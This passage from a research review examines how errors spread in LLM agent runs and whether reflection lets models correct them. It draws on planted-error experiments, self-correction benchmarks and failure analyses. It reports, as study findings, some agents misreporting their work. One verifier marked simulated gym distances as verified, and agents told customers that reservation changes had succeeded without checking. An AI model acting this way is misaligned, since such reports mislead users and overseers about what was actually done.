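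Rahman and colleagues also report that root errors fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 46% in the middle and 39% at the end, as one would expect if earlier errors caused a growing share of later ones. However, a language model labeled which errors were inherited, and part of the trend may arise because there are more earlier errors to identify as a cause late in a run.

The labels can also hide how an error carries over into later steps. Rahman and colleagues judge each step on the evidence the agent had, so a step that follows sensibly from a false belief can count as correct. An annotator could reasonably mark the `cd` run as one or two wrong steps followed by many correct ones. The run would then look like a quick recovery in the step-to-step rates.

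Failed runs often seem to end on a correct-looking step after an earlier mistake. In 84.1% of the failed bug-fixing and terminal runs, the last step was labeled "correct". Some of those runs had no marked mistake, so their last step was automatically correct. But even if all of the roughly 43% of failed runs without a marked mistake are among that 84.1%, about seven in ten of the other failed runs must have ended this way.

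The rates may therefore overstate the effect of an error because tasks differ, or understate it because of how annotators label later steps. These data don't show which bias is larger. Deliberately inserting an error into a run avoids the first bias, and scoring the final result instead of each step avoids the second.

### Planting one wrong argument

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, introduced errors into the tool calls of agents that answer requests using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After the agent wrote its first tool call, but before the tool ran, the harness replaced one important argument with a wrong value that the tool would still accept. For example, it changed London to Manchester, moved a date by 180 days, or replaced one patient's identifier with another's. The agent then received the result of the altered call and carried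 on.

Each model attempted the same task once with the planted error and once without it, which gave 1,085 pairs of runs. A program derived the correct calls and answer from the user's request and checked each run against them. The share of wrong runs rose from 52.4% without the planted error to 74.5% with it, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). In 286 pairs only the run with the planted error was wrong, and in 47 pairs only the run without it was wrong, presumably because repeated runs of the same model vary.

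The average includes many pairs in which the planted error could have no effect. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the harness took the answer and ended the run without calling the tool. In 351 pairs, neither run executed a tool, so both counted as wrong with or without the planted error. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed the tool's checks, the share of wrong runs rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram treats this larger figure as descriptive rather than causal, because it depends on selecting pairs by what happened after the error was planted.

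| Model | Wrong without planted error | Wrong with planted error | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% | 36.0 |
| o3-mini (35 pairs) | 22.9% | 57.1% | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.3% | 75.4% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7% | 58.3% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | 69.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% | 0.6 |

Each model other than o3-mini contributed 175 pairs. The models in the bottom two rows usually didn't execute a tool, so the error had no call to pass through, and these rows aren't evidence of robustness. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o-mini mostly made no calls or made calls that failed the tool's checks.

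The planted error turned 286 runs from right to wrong. In 157 of them, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 135 of those 157, the final answer contained values that the correct call would not have supported, so the error reached the user. In most of the other 129 runs, the agent left out a required call (48), refused to answer (39) or reported results it had no basis for (27).

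The scoring rule makes some of this harm unavoidable. A run counted as correct only if the right call was executed, so an agent that received the altered result had to notice the problem and repeat the call. The experiment in effect measured how often agents did this, and in this setting they rarely did. But the effect isn't just a product of strict scoring, because the final answers also contained wrong values.

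The planted error also differs from most errors that agents make on their own. The agent had usually made the right request but received the answer to a different one, which is more like a faulty tool than a mistaken belief. An agent that had chosen Manchester itself would presumably have had even less reason to doubt the result. But the error came in the first call, where it could do the most damage, and Gurram didn't test errors in later calls.

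All seven models are much older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the size of the effect depends on the harness. For example, the prompt didn't tell the models which arguments each tool expected. When Gurram added that information in a separate run without planted errors, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The result is good evidence that a single wrong argument can ruin a run, but the 22-point figure shouldn't be applied to other agents.

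### Why the judges missed most of the damage

Gurram also had three language models judge the same 1,085 pairs by majority vote. By this measure, the planted error raised the share of wrong runs by only 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The judges compared each answer with a reference text from the benchmark, but these texts, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", described the task without giving the answer. From that text alone, a judge can't tell whether the temperature in the answer is right or whether the agent looked it up. The judges marked about two thirds of the runs as wrong with or without the planted error, which made any effect of the error hard to detect. When a simpler method checked the answers for words from the reference, the planted error appeared to help slightly.

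Human annotators had the same difficulty. Three people labelled 100 of the altered runs from the same descriptive references and agreed closely. The checking program disagreed with their majority verdict on 18 of the 85 runs it could score. Gurram compared these 18 cases with the correct tool results, which supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none, while 2 were unclear. The comparison is not fully independent, because it had only one adjudicator and the program's rules were developed with parts of the same data in view. Still, it suggests that studies that judge final answers without the correct values could miss most of the harm from an early error.

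### Past mistakes as a pattern to continue

In the experiment with planted arguments, the error spread because later steps relied on a wrong value. Sinha and colleagues tested whether past mistakes also make a model less accurate on later steps that don't depend on them.

The task was simple enough to require no planning or knowledge. The model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. In each turn, it received one of these words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and ranged from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

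All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, however, fewer than half of the attempts by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. Per-turn accuracy also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate.

Accuracy might fall because the context grows longer, whatever it contains, or because the model reacts to its own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones with a controlled share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was equally long each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors in it.

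Both the length of the history and the errors in it lowered accuracy. With an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and found that larger models were no less prone to it. They think it happens because models learn to predict the likely continuation of a text, and a series of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

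A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The fall in accuracy therefore came from new errors, not from the old wrong total carried into each answer. This differs from the `cd` run, where the agent's later work was competent but rested on a false belief.

Sinha and colleagues report that recent reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did not become less accurate when their history contained mistakes. They also tested how many additions a model could do correctly in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four without writing out its reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, did over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Since most agents now run on reasoning models, this self-conditioning may matter less than it did, at least on simple and repetitive tasks.

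That doesn't protect a reasoning model from a false premise. In the addition task, a model that ignores the pattern of errors still inherits the wrong total unless it adds up all the earlier numbers again. Reasoning models may also inherit errors when they use tools. In Gurram's experiment, the reasoning model o3-mini was the most accurate of the seven models when no error was planted. Planting an error still raised its share of wrong runs by 34 percentage points, though this was measured on only 35 pairs.

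### Did the agent have a chance to notice?

When an agent carries on with a planted error, it has overlooked evidence of the error only if that evidence appeared during its run. A benchmark can ensure that a way to recover exists, but not that the agent comes across it. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), for instance, tests agents that have to find useful tools in a very large collection. Its "block mode" disrupts some of the useful sequences of tools while keeping every task solvable, so an agent has to change its plan and find another route. Whether the agent sees the information that would lead it to that route depends on where it searches.

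He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that a test with planted errors can show an agent relying on an error despite contrary evidence only if that evidence was in the agent's context before it first used the false information. Otherwise, the test shows only that the error spread. Evidence that the agent found later, or could have found with one more command, doesn't meet this condition.

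They checked how often the condition holds with five agents built on 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents handled simulated customer requests to an airline and a shop in 1,191 runs with planted errors. One type of error closely resembles the silent `cd` failure. The agent asks the airline's system to change a reservation, and the system reports success but changes nothing. The agent can discover this by rereading the reservation.

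In the main analysis, 141 runs contained this false report of success. The agent relied on it in 101 of them, usually by telling the customer that the change had gone through. In only 17 of those 101 runs had the agent already seen the unchanged reservation. It saw the reservation afterwards in another 27 and never saw it in the remaining 57. A benchmark that reported only the overall rate of 101 in 141 would not distinguish agents that overlooked the evidence from agents that never looked for it.

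The models differed widely in whether they checked the reservation before making a claim. GPT-5.6 Luna had the unchanged reservation in its context before making any claim in all 29 of its runs, and relied on the false report in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never had it in its context and relied on the false report in all 30 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra usually read the reservation only after making the claim, and relied on the false report in all 25 of its runs.

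He and colleagues then removed a cue in the interface that prompted agents to read the reservation back. Without it, agents read the reservation back in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. This suggests that a small change in the harness can determine whether an error spreads. They caution that the comparison doesn't prove that seeing the evidence made the difference, since removing the cue may have affected the agents in other ways.

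Agents also adopted planted errors when the same record contained evidence against them. In one type of error, the system returned a reservation with the return flight moved to an earlier date. The outbound flight in the record showed that the dates were impossible, but the agent used the false date in all 149 runs. In another type, the record gave the wrong payment type, although the payment's identifier indicated the right one, and the agents adopted the error in 89 of 150 runs. In both cases the agent had to connect two pieces of information, which is harder than reading that a reservation hasn't changed.

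The objection applies to Gurram's experiment. The 22 points are good evidence that one wrong argument makes later steps and answers wrong. But we can't tell from them how many agents overlooked a visible contradiction, because Gurram didn't record whether the result of the altered call revealed the wrong city or date before the agent used it.

Timing also affects what an agent can still correct. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the false report, 26 no longer accepted the report at the end of the run. But by then the agent had usually told the customer that the flight had changed, and He and colleagues don't count a change of mind as repairing what the agent has already done.

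## What does a reflection step read, and can it correct an error without new evidence?

In the 57 runs where the agent relied on the airline system's false report and never saw the unchanged reservation, nothing in its context contradicted the report, so rereading its own work could not have revealed the problem. The errors a reflection step can correct therefore depend first on what the harness gives the model to read.

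### Three ways to build reflection into a run

In the simplest design, the model criticises its own draft and then rewrites it. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model M for three kinds of call:

y₀ = M(p_gen, x)

fₜ = M(p_fb, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Here x is the task, yₜ is draft number t, and fₜ is the feedback on that draft. Each p is a fixed prompt with worked examples. The feedback call reads the task, the current draft and examples of good feedback. The rewriting call also reads every earlier draft and comment, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops when the feedback meets a stopping condition or after four rounds. This is unaided reflection because the loop receives no outside information.

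*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) kept this cycle but let the model use tools while it criticises. To check a factual answer, the model writes a search query, and the harness adds up to 400 characters from the top web page to the context. The model writes maths answers as Python programs, and to check one, the harness runs the program and adds the result or the error message. The rewriting call then reads the task, the current draft and a critique that contains these results.

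Both designs work on a single output. *Reflect before Act* (Zeng, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2025) puts reflection inside an agent's loop. Before each new action, the model reads the task, a worked example and the record of its actions and observations so far. In one reply, it judges whether an earlier action was wrong, gives a corrected version if so, and proposes the next action. The harness executes the correction if there is one, and otherwise the proposed next action.

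| Design | When the model reflects | What the reflecting call reads | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | After each draft | Task, current draft, examples of feedback | None |
| CRITIC | After each draft | Task, current draft, examples, tool results | Search results or program output |
| Reflect before Act | Before each action | Task, worked example, actions and observations so far | The latest observation |

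Reflexion, another well-known design, differs from all three in that the agent stores its reflection for a later attempt at the task.

### What rereading cannot add

Information theory limits what reflection can do without new evidence. Let S be the fact the agent needs to get right, such as whether it is inside the repository. Let C be everything the model reads and R the reflection it writes. The *mutual information* I(S;C) measures, in bits, how much C reduces uncertainty about S. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. C can include what the model learned in training, since that is available on every call.

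The information that C and R together carry about S can be added up in two ways:

I(S;C) + I(S;R|C) = I(S;R) + I(S;C|R)

The term I(S;R|C) is what R reveals about S to someone who already knows C. A fixed model writes R from C, with some random sampling that has nothing to do with S, so this term is zero. The last term, I(S;C|R), can't be negative. Therefore

I(S;R) = I(S;C) − I(S;C|R) ≤ I(S;C).

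The data-processing inequality implies that a reflection, however long or careful, can't contain more information about the true state than the context it came from.

Suppose the move in the silent `cd` run was equally likely to have worked or failed. The terminal prints nothing either way, so the empty output carries zero bits of information about the agent's location. A reflection step that reads only this output can do no better than chance at judging whether the move worked. Running `pwd` would supply the missing bit. If each observation included a shell prompt with the current folder, the context already contained that bit.

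A reflection cannot supply missing evidence, but it can change what the agent does next. Its most useful result in that case is a decision to look for the evidence. For example, the thought "I have not checked where I am" contains no information about the folder, but it can lead the agent to run `pwd`, which prints the current folder's path.

What the agent should do therefore depends on where the evidence against its error is.

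If the evidence is already in the context, as in the `sudo` case, a reflection can correct the error.

If the evidence exists only in the environment, as with the unchanged reservation, the agent needs a new observation.

Even a new observation may not be enough to correct an error in the task description. Suppose a customer asks for a flight on the 14th but means the 15th. The airline's records show which flights exist, but not which one the customer wants. If there is no flight on the 14th, the agent can tell that something is wrong, but only the customer can supply the correct date.

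Zhao and colleagues recorded what triggered decisive errors, which gives a rough idea of how common the first two situations are. Neglected requirements, misread output and ignored signals triggered about 23% of these errors, and in such cases the evidence is normally in the context. False premises and skipped checks triggered about 34%, and many of these errors probably needed a new observation to correct.

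The evidence available to a reflection step can also change during a run. In the `cd` run, git's error message added evidence about the folder to the context.

### Why rereading can still help

Unaided reflection can still help despite this limit, because the model's first answer may not have used all the evidence in the context. In an addition problem, for example, the numbers determine the answer, so the context already contains all the evidence needed. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, R1 had no further evidence about the sum, but it could do far more additions in one turn than DeepSeek-V3 could without written reasoning.

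A model that rereads its own draft has no more evidence than it had before writing it. If it treats the draft as independent support for its answer, it counts the same evidence twice.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue more pessimistically that a well-trained model with a good prompt should already give its best answer, so asking it for feedback may only lead it to a worse one. This claim goes further than the mathematics supports. Experiments are needed to show whether a first answer leaves usable evidence unused, and the result may vary by model and task.

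### The early tests

Huang and colleagues tested this with three calls to the model. It answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with its own feedback in the context. Nobody told it whether the first answer was right. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
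|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

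Accuracy fell in every row. When the harness used the correct answers to stop the model from revising an answer that was already right, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. The earlier studies that reported large gains had relied on such answer keys. A key gives the model only one bit per attempt, whether the answer is right or wrong, but the model lacked that information on these tasks.

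Part of the fall is a matter of proportion. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the chance that reflection fixes a wrong answer and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − p)·f − p·h.

GPT-4 initially answered 191 of its 200 GSM8K questions correctly. Even if reflection had fixed half of the nine wrong answers, the score would have fallen if it had also changed more than about 2.4% of the right answers to wrong ones. A more accurate model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that reflection could change, so it needs to be very good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

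The wording of the review request also mattered. In the examples they print, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which implied that there were some. With the mildest of three requests ("Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation"), GPT-4-Turbo's final score on each test was only one question in 200 lower than its starting score. The results are strong evidence that reflection harmed GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, but for GPT-4-Turbo they mainly show that it didn't help.

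Madaan and colleagues had reported large gains from the same kind of reflection, though not in maths. With Self-Refine, raters' preference for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its maths score went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of the maths answers. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose to at least five points.

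Huang and colleagues argue that some of the other gains came from the prompts. In one task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt included an instruction to identify missing concepts. Self-Refine raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and reflection lowered that to 75.1%. The feedback prompt had added information about the task, so the improvement wasn't evidence that the model could find errors unaided. This objection fits tasks whose requirements are easy to state up front, but it may apply less to dialogue, where the qualities of a good reply are harder to list.

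### When the evidence is in the question

Gou and colleagues ran CRITIC with and without its tools, a rough test of whether it matters where the evidence is. Factual questions usually don't contain their own answers. On these questions, CRITIC with search raised the average F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 5.6 points for text-davinci-003 and 7.7 points for ChatGPT. Without search, the score fell by 0.03 points for text-davinci-003 and rose by 2.3 points for ChatGPT.

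A maths problem, by contrast, normally contains everything needed to solve it. In two tests, models that criticised their own programs made most of their gains without seeing the programs' output. ChatGPT's score on GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 77.0% without the output and to 78.2% with it. On TabMWP, whose problems refer to a table of data, text-davinci-003's score rose from 64.6% to 84.9% without the output and to 87.6% with it.

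The pattern fits the information limit, but the evidence is mixed. Without the tool, text-davinci-003 lost 1.8 points on GSM8K. On SVAMP, another set of maths problems, it lost 3.3 points with or without the tool. The worked examples in the critique prompts may also have given the models information about TabMWP that the original prompt left out, much as in the concept-writing task. Gou and colleagues conclude that feedback from tools is crucial, but their results on factual questions support this better than their results on maths problems.

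### Finding an error and fixing it

Huang and colleagues attributed the problem to models being unable to properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding and correcting errors separately. The models were generally poor at locating a mistake in a chain of reasoning, even an unambiguous one. When the researchers gave them its location, performance improved on all five reasoning tasks.

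A model can fail to correct an answer on its own and still have the skill to repair it when told where the error is. This doesn't show that unaided correction works, since the error's location is new information.

Finding an error can be hard even when the model has the evidence it needs. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the error in a student's maths solution when they are also given the correct solution, although comparing the two would in principle be enough.

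Results from Madaan and colleagues suggest that finding the error isn't the only obstacle to correcting it. They read 35 cases, from maths and code optimisation, in which Self-Refine had failed to improve an answer. The feedback had put the problem in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it badly. The sample is small, and making slow code faster differs from finding a logical mistake, so these results don't contradict Tyen and colleagues. In both studies, though, most of the failures arose before the model began to rewrite.

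*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the negative conclusion. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to write. It did find that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training in self-correction, and on a few tasks unusually well suited to it. The training exception has since become more important because developers now train reasoning models on long traces that include corrections.

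### The same error as someone else's and as the model's own

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't recognise it, or because it doesn't check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by showing each model the same error twice. In one version, the wrong answer appears in the user's message. In the other, it appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The question and the error are identical. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

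1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 40% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 50%. The errors ranged from trivial claims, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to flawed solutions to multi-step maths problems.

Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The models evidently could correct many of these errors, but often didn't when the errors appeared in their own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Since "Wait" adds no information about the maths, the reduction is direct evidence that the first pass had left usable information in the context.

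Training seems to be part of the cause. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in public training data. The median example in the ordinary instruction datasets contained none, while the medians in two large sets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. After further training on 5,306 reasoning traces, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's blind spot shrank by 76%. Most of those traces were not about maths, yet the model got better at correcting maths errors, so it had probably learned to check its work more generally.

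Tsui also directly changed the internal activity of two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He first measured the average difference in activity between when a model read an error in its own reply and when it read the same error in the user's message. Shifting the activity toward the user-message pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies, while a random shift of the same size generally had little effect. "Wait" barely shifted the activity in this direction, so it appears to work differently.

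Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so, as he points out, it doesn't estimate how many mistakes models could catch in normal use. When he presented models' own uncorrected errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of those catches may be due more to the second attempt than to the change of role. The models missed the rest, perhaps because they lacked the necessary knowledge.

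The main datasets also contain only wrong answers, so a model that doubted everything would do well on them. They can't be used to measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. The results of Huang and colleagues show why that matters.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, phi-4-reasoning-plus and the thinking modes of several Qwen3 models, have little or no blind spot on Tsui's test. But a small blind spot means only that a model corrects its own errors about as often as a user's, and it may still miss many of both. For example, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on R1's reasoning had a blind spot of almost zero on the hardest dataset, but it corrected only 49% of the errors there, whether they were presented as its own or as the user's.

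Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, studied errors that reasoning models make themselves. Such models often reach one solution and then try others before giving a final answer. Jiang and colleagues compared the first solution with the later ones on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They left out the cases where both were right and divided the rest as follows:

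| Test and model | Right, then wrong | Wrong both times | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25, Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 79.1% | 5.4% |
| AIME25, Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 79.9% | 7.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 82.7% | 2.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 14.1% | 82.8% | 3.1% |

In all ten combinations of model and test that Jiang and colleagues report, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right. The ratio was lowest for Qwen3-32B on AIME25, at just under two to one. They say that later solutions stay wrong after a wrong first one in 75% to 83% of cases. This seems to understate the problem, because those percentages include cases where the first solution was right. When the first solution was wrong, later ones stayed wrong 92% to 99% of the time. The table omits cases where the solutions stayed right, so it can't show how often a right first solution is followed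 by a wrong one.

These figures don't conflict with Tsui's results. A reasoning model can catch many errors before it completes its first solution, and the errors that remain are likely to be the ones that are hardest for it to detect. In a later attempt, the model works from the same question plus a wrong solution that may influence its answer.

Jiang and colleagues also told Qwen3-8B, at different points in its reasoning, that it had made an error early on. When told during its first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. When told during later solutions, it did so about 5% of the time, edited the text but kept using the faulty logic in 64.2% of cases, and did not correct the error at all in 31.1%. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that even a correct warning helps less once the model has built a lot of reasoning on the error.

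### Repeating the mistake after a warning

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a task with many possible answers but strict rules. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to write four items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models could not copy or lightly adapt items from existing versions of the test.

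Three language models judged each item, and an item failed if any judge found a fault. The tested model then had to explain the failure, write advice for itself and try again. Its reflection had some outside help, since it was told which items had failed.

The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but only failed items got another attempt, so the score could not fall. The success rate per attempt is a better measure, and it barely rose, from 23% on first attempts to about 27% on later ones. When the models had to invent items, it fell from 17% to about 13%. When they could look for existing trick questions from outside the test, it rose from 29% to about 44%, perhaps because a model warned about one question can easily pick another.

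Of the 567 later attempts that failed, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as before. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce 74.7%, because a few faults are very common, so the excess is about 11 percentage points. Simply asking the model to replace the failed items worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third, in which the model explained its failure, did somewhat better.

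A reflection can repeat an error while appearing to address it. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in number each day. Its reasoning described the riddle as widely shared and not part of the test, although it is one of the test's standard questions. After the item failed, the model justified the same choice again and resubmitted the riddle.

The reasoning models did no better than the others at this task. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since human coders and the judging models agreed only moderately (kappa 0.54). Even so, the result suggests a limit to Tsui's finding, since a model may readily correct an arithmetic slip in its own text and still fail to check a rule it has just restated.

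### How far this carries over to agents

The reasoning models named in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Some evidence suggests the basic difficulty remains. The agents in the study by He and colleagues ran on 2026 models and still used the impossible flight date every time. But that experiment didn't ask the agents to reflect, so it can't show whether a separate review would have helped.

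Tests on single answers probably overstate what rereading alone can do for an agent. A maths question usually contains all the evidence needed to check the answer, whereas an agent's false premise may concern a file or folder it has never looked at. However, an agent receives a new observation at almost every step, and it can often request the one it needs.

It is also hard to tell whether the blind spot Tsui found occurs in agent loops. An agent's earlier thoughts typically appear in the context as its own, as in the condition where models did badly. But the model starts a new reply after each observation, as in the condition where models did well. Tsui could not vary these two features separately, so his results don't show which matters more in a loop.

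Of these tests, only the one by Zeng and colleagues took place inside an agent loop. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their design completed 61 of 100 purchases in WebShop, compared with 29 for ReAct and 37 for ADAPT, which splits failed tasks into smaller ones. In AlfWorld, it solved 98.5% of tasks, compared with 91.8% for ReAct. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects, it solved 99.5%, compared with 80% for ReAct and 99% for ADAPT.

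This is grounded reflection, and Zeng and colleagues say the method depends on feedback from the environment. In TextCraft, for example, the agent often tried to pick up an object that it had to craft, and the failed attempt gave it a reason to try something else. Corrections made up 8.7% to 22.8% of the model's calls, depending on the environment.

The size of the benefit from reflection is less certain. Zeng and colleagues did not test their own prompts with the reflection removed. They used the original ReAct and ADAPT prompts, adding instructions only about the output format, but their own WebShop prompt also explains which options the agent may click. Some of the 32-point gain over ReAct on WebShop may therefore come from clearer instructions. Agents can also usually recover from errors in the three environments by following a wrong action with a better one. Zeng and colleagues give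 the example of an email, which an agent can't take back, though it can send a correction.

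## How often do agents notice their own mistakes?

Most tests of reflection prompt a model to review its work. An agent in an ordinary run gets no such prompt, so its chance of correcting a mistake depends partly on how often it notices one on its own. Studies that measure this often fail to distinguish whether the context contains evidence of the error, whether the agent mentions the problem, and whether it acts on it.

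In the `sudo` case, the agent's context contained a message implying that the folder existed, but the agent never mentioned this. An agent can also mention a problem and then carry on as before, in which case rereading its context probably won't help much.

### Noticing the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues studied the 1,122 runs that contained a first mistake. They used a language model to check whether the agent's reasoning after the mistake ever acknowledged going wrong, and if so, whether the agent had noticed on its own or was reacting to an error message.

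The agents never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of these runs. They caught it when nothing was visibly broken in only about one run in seven. If that is a share of the same 1,122 runs, an error message prompted the agent to notice the mistake in most of the remaining 47%.

This measure counts an agent as having noticed a mistake even if it notices late. The agent in the `cd` run would have counted if it had acknowledged that it was in the wrong folder after git's error at step 23, when it had already built the whole site there.

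Rahman and colleagues call the 38.5% a lower bound on how often agents fail to notice their mistakes, because the judge needs visible reasoning to score a run. Presumably they mean that runs without visible thoughts can't be counted as failures to notice. But missing thoughts could also inflate the figure, since an agent that silently notices and fixes an error leaves no acknowledgement. The problem is greatest in bug fixing, because some of those runs used OpenHands and show no thoughts. The agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of bug-fixing cases.

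The 38.5% is therefore better read as a rough estimate than as a strict bound. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on noticing directional because they come from smaller samples than the classification of errors.

### Evidence that agents left unused

An agent can notice an error only if the run produces evidence of it, so Wang and colleagues checked for evidence separately. In 68 of their 95 failed runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of those 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the error arose.

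| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| It was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |

The remaining run presumably belongs to another category in their protocol, for evidence that no agent saw. In one of the 19 runs with an acknowledgement, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

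Wang and colleagues also found 29 runs in which an agent, tool or verifier flagged that something had gone wrong, whether or not it identified the original error. In 17 of them, the flag came from the agent that had made the error or from the orchestrator directing it. Tools or verifiers raised it in 9 runs and other agents in 3. In another 14 runs, agents only expressed uncertainty, for example by asking someone to verify a result, and nobody followed up.

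An agent can flag a problem without finding the mistake that caused it. The orchestrator in Magentic-One keeps a ledger of the team's progress, which can reveal that the agents are stuck in a loop. Recognising the loop is easier than recognising the false belief behind it, and the agents often changed their next action but kept the belief.

These figures also depend on a single language model, which was told that every run had failed and searched for contradictions. Contradictions are easier to see in hindsight, so some of the 41 cases of unmentioned evidence may have been less obvious to an agent in the middle of the task.

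### Why failed runs give a misleading rate

Agents acted on contradicting evidence in 7 of 68 cases, but the sample includes only failed runs. Agents that catch an error in time often go on to solve the task, so the rate across all runs is probably higher.

Suppose that agents act on the evidence in a share a of all runs that contain it. Let f₁ be the chance that a run still fails when the agent acts on the evidence, and f₀ the chance that it fails when the agent doesn't. Among the failed runs, the share in which the agent acted is

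a·f₁ / (a·f₁ + (1 − a)·f₀).

Failed runs alone are not enough to tell how often agents act on the evidence. Wang and colleagues found that agents did so in almost exactly 10% of failed runs. That would happen if agents act on the evidence half the time and doing so cuts the chance of failure from 90% to 10%. It would also happen if they act on it only 10% of the time and doing so makes no difference to the outcome.

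The results are better in a sample that includes successful runs. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents or worked across several applications. Two language models drafted labels for each error, and three researchers checked the labels. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 recorded errors without outside help.

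In 553 of these repairs, the agent visibly recognised the error, either by acknowledging it or by taking an action clearly aimed at correcting it. Agents therefore recognised and repaired at least 39% of all the errors. They may also have recognised some of the 678 errors they didn't repair, so the total share they visibly recognised could be between 39% and 88%.

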